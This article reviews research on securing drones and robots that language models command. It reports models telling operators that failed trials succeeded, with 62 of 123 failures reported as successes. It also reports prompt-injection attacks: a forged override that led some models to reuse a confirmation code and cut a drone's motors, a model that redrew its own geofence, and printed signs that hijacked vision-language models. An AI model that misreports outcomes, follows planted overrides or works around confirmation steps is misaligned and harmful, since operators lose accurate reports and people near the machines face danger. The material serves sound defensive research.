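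The same server then flew real quadcopters, with a human pilot ready to take over by radio. The models completed 25 of 27 scored trials. When one model ordered an airborne drone to a point 30 metres outside its geofence, the server rejected the command and the drone held its position.

### Models that confirmed their own commands

The server performed worse when a model persisted with a harmful task. In this simulated test, the model received a message disguised as a system override, which claimed that dangerous actions had already been approved. The message arrived as the operator's request, so the test resembles a hijacked ground station more than a planted web page.

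The server rejected every forged approval code and an order to climb to 5,000 metres. One model, Qwen3-235B, tried in a single turn to cut the motors, force the drone to arm, climb to that height and erase the flight logs, but the server refused all four calls.

But some models kept trying. They requested a critical action, received a genuine code along with the server's warning, and repeated the request with the code. The server then cut the simulated drone's motors, as it would have for a legitimate operator. In individual trials, it also shut off the power or erased the flight logs.

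Of the eleven configurations in the main tests, only Grok 4.20 with its reasoning turned off completed the confirmation and cut the motors, and it did so in all ten of its trials. With reasoning turned on, the same model refused every time. This difference comes from one model and may not hold for others. Larger models were not necessarily safer either. Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion parameters, eventually cut the motors, and so did a Gemma model with about 4 billion.

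One trial with GPT-5.2 exposed a different fault: the emergency stop had a mode that cut the motors without requiring a code, although the ordinary command for cutting them required one. The model refused the false override but then called the emergency stop in that mode. Ramos Silva and Burke have since closed the gap. They count the trial as a pass because the model rejected the attack, which seems generous, since the server still executed a command to cut the motors.

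The confirmation step failed because the server gave the code to the model that the step was supposed to restrain. A warning can make a person reconsider, but a model already following the attacker's instructions can copy the code into its next call. The code proves that the second request came from whoever received the first reply, not that a person agreed.

Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that the second step has to use a channel the model cannot write to. For example, the server could prompt the operator to press a button on a separate device. They have not built or tested this. The button press would probably cause less approval fatigue than Claude Code's permission requests, because an operator rarely needs to cut the motors in flight. It would not help if the attacker also controlled the separate device.

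The limits on altitude, speed and area held because no code could unlock them. But they could not prevent the motor cut, because a drone with stopped motors can fall inside its permitted area.

On a real aircraft, the model that received the false override refused it within ten seconds and never tried to arm the drone. The real server was therefore never tested with a model that complied, and the hardware test neither reproduced the failure nor ruled it out.

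### Stricter tool descriptions

An ordinary Model Context Protocol tool description gives a tool's name and inputs but has no field specifying which callers may use it. Ramos Silva and Burke cite a comparison showing that such a description stops little by itself. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) proposes a stricter "manifest" for small devices. The manifest gives each input a type, a unit and a permitted range, and names the permission each action requires. A software bridge blocks any call that breaks these rules before it reaches the device.

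The test device was a smart lamp with tools to set its brightness, change its label and restart it. Five models received hostile prompts, and Yang checked the calls they produced against each set of rules. Of 160 calls that followed prompt injections, the ordinary descriptions blocked two (1%) and the manifest blocked 125 (78%).

The breakdown makes the 78% less impressive as a measure of safety:

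| What the model tried to do | Calls | Refused by the manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Put the planted text in the lamp's label | 153 | 118 |
| Restart the lamp | 7 | 7 |

Most of the refusals came from rules about the length and characters of a label. An unauthorised restart is closer to what would matter on a drone than a long or odd label on a lamp, which is a nuisance. The manifest blocked all seven restarts because the models did not have permission for that action. In a separate test, where the prompts asked directly for a restart, the manifest blocked all 138 calls and the ordinary descriptions blocked none of them.

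Yang also revised the manifest after the first run, in which it had no rules for the content of text and only 30% of the injection calls were refused. With the new rules, 50% of the same calls were refused. The 78% figure comes from a later, larger set. A well-written description in OpenAPI, an established format for web services, performed exactly as well as the manifest. The gain therefore came from stating permissions and limits, which developers can do without adopting a new protocol. The manifest's advantage is that it works on chips too small for web software.

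The study did not include leading closed models such as GPT or Claude, and a lamp has far fewer ways to cause harm than a drone. A manifest also cannot catch a wrong value that is within the permitted range. If a drone is allowed to fly at 5 to 100 metres, an attacker can change a commanded height from 80 to 20 metres without breaking any rule, even if a 30-metre building is in the way.

### Faults that no command check can see

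One of the real quadcopters had a fault similar in effect to the spoofing of the helicopter at White Sands. Nearby electronics heated its barometer, and air from the propellers cooled the sensor at take-off. The cooling registered as a climb, so the autopilot lowered the aircraft to compensate, while every altitude display stayed steady. DroneServer's checks could not detect the fault because the command was correct and the error was in the altitude measurement.

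A model can also rely on false information from its own tools. Across all their tests, Ramos Silva and Burke counted 123 failed trials, and the models reported 62 of them to the operator as successes. In 30 of those 62, the model repeated a false success message from DroneServer. In one of those 30, the model reported that the mission was complete in the same message that gave the drone's true position, 1,209 metres from the launch point.

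Ramos Silva and Burke scored every trial from flight data and server logs, so they did not count these false reports as successes.

### Printed signs in a camera's view

The models in the DroneServer tests received data such as position and speed, but no images. An attacker has another way to influence a model that also receives camera images, because the model can read any words in the scene. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz et al., 2025) tested whether printed text could mislead such vision-language models in four settings.

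In the first test, a drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two rooftops, and the attacker wanted it to choose the crowded one. In the second, a drone searched for a police car, and the attacker wanted it to pick a civilian car. In the third, a model had to choose a car's next action from street photographs, often with pedestrians in the way. The fourth used a small real vehicle with another vehicle blocking its path, so the correct decision was to stop.

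The table gives the share of trials in which the model made the attacker's choice, with and without a sign. The first three rows use images that the researchers had not used when designing the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5 8B, no sign | InternVL2.5 8B, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0.0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Tracking a car from the air | 0.0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
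| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Real vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Real vehicle, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL, an open model, made many of these mistakes even without a sign. In the driving task, adding the sign raised its error rate by only about 18 percentage points, and both error rates have wide margins. GPT-4o almost never made the attacker's choice without a sign, so the attack caused nearly all of its errors.

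GPT-4o was also the easier model to mislead in every row. Burbano and colleagues say it was more vulnerable on new images because it reads text better. A more capable model may therefore be more at risk from signs unless its developers also teach it when to ignore them.

The researchers then let a model control a simulated drone through a whole landing. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on a roof covered in debris in 92% of runs with a sign, even though the camera's angle and the lighting kept changing. UC Santa Cruz's news release, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, gives somewhat different rates, including 68.1% for landing, because it reports an earlier version of the study.

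On the real vehicle, GPT-4o identified the obstacle and the risk of a collision but then instructed the vehicle to proceed, citing the sign. It had enough correct information to make the safe choice but gave the words on the sign more weight.

The landing sign was a false observation about the roof, and the driving sign was a forged command to the vehicle. Both reached the model through the same camera, so a drone that reads signs lacks an ordinary autopilot's separation between commands and observations.

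The attackers had the advantage of knowing the model's task and standing instructions and being able to test signs on it beforehand. Both models are also old now, and the study does not show how current ones would perform. However, the attackers had no access to the vehicle's software, and one sign could work from several viewpoints.

### Defences against misleading signs

Burbano and colleagues propose three kinds of defence but test none. Software could filter text out of the images or look for injected instructions in the model's output. Developers could train the model to ignore commands in a scene. Researchers could adapt mathematical guarantees developed against adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that confuse image recognition.

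The first two could remove information the vehicle needs. The presentation slides, also titled *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), point out that a vehicle has to read stop signs, that it may be unable to tell which signs are legitimate, and that some signs move. A temporary sign held up by a road worker may be the most important instruction on the street.

Authenticating signs would work only where the trusted people are known in advance. A household could register the people whose instructions its robot should follow, but a drone in a disaster area may need to follow instructions from a rescuer who isn't registered. UC Santa Cruz reports that the group still plans to explore authentication, along with ways to check that an instruction fits the robot's mission.

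A check against the mission is more promising for open settings, but it should not rely only on the model that read the sign. Burbano and colleagues note that simpler image-recognition systems cannot be hijacked this way, because they do not interpret language. A separate detector for people and obstacles could therefore block a landing regardless of the sign's text. An attacker might still fool the detector with a printed pattern, but would have to fool two different systems at once.

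### Safeguards that carried over, and those that needed redesign

Limits on altitude, speed and area work the same way whether a person or a language model gives the order, although DroneServer placed copies of them outside the autopilot. The limits are still vulnerable to false position data.

A geofence can cause problems if the model flying the drone can set it. In one simulated trial, GLM-4.7-Flash flew to a hospital, drew a new geofence around it and switched the geofence on. Every command it sent to fly home was then rejected. Limits should therefore be set by someone or something outside the model's control.

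Here, too, the autopilot could fly without its commander. During a simulated survey, Ramos Silva and Burke shut down the program issuing commands, and the drone reached four more points in its flight plan before another program connected about four minutes later. A drone would continue a harmful plan just as reliably, so DroneServer checks the whole plan against its fence before uploading it.

The human pilot's radio switch needed no redesign either. It cuts the motors without going through the model or the server, and it worked on both real aircraft the team tested it on. However, it requires a pilot close enough to see the problem and reach the drone by radio.

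Confirmation needed the most obvious redesign, because the person who approves a dangerous command has to be separate from the model that requests it. Timing also had to move from the model to the autopilot or the server, because a model has no clock. When asked to hover for about ten seconds, the models kept the drone hovering for 1.1 to 26.7 seconds, and only 26 of 110 trials came within two seconds of the request. An operator therefore cannot safely rely on a model to land the drone if no message arrives for five seconds.

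Permissions also had to change, because a MAVLink key cannot limit a model to its current task. General safety limits cannot either, because a hijacked drone can fly to the wrong place at a safe height and speed. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) addresses this with a mission record that the operator confirms and software then signs. The model cannot change the record, and a checkpoint compares each proposed action with it before the robot moves.

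AuthGuard-R also withholds the signed record and the detailed reasons for a refusal from the model, which gives a hijacked model less information about how to get past the checkpoint. DroneServer instead explains each refusal, which can help a well-behaved model correct its mistakes. In ordinary tasks on ArduPilot, models still succeeded in 46 of the 67 trials in which at least one call failed or was refused. A designer could fully explain harmless errors, such as a missing input, and give less detail about refusals of critical commands.

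A single check before the robot moves may also not be enough, because the surroundings can change during the movement. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (2026), a paper on excavators, ties permission to one exact motion and repeats the checks while the machine carries it out. Similarly, a drone could check its landing site again during the descent, in case someone has walked onto it.
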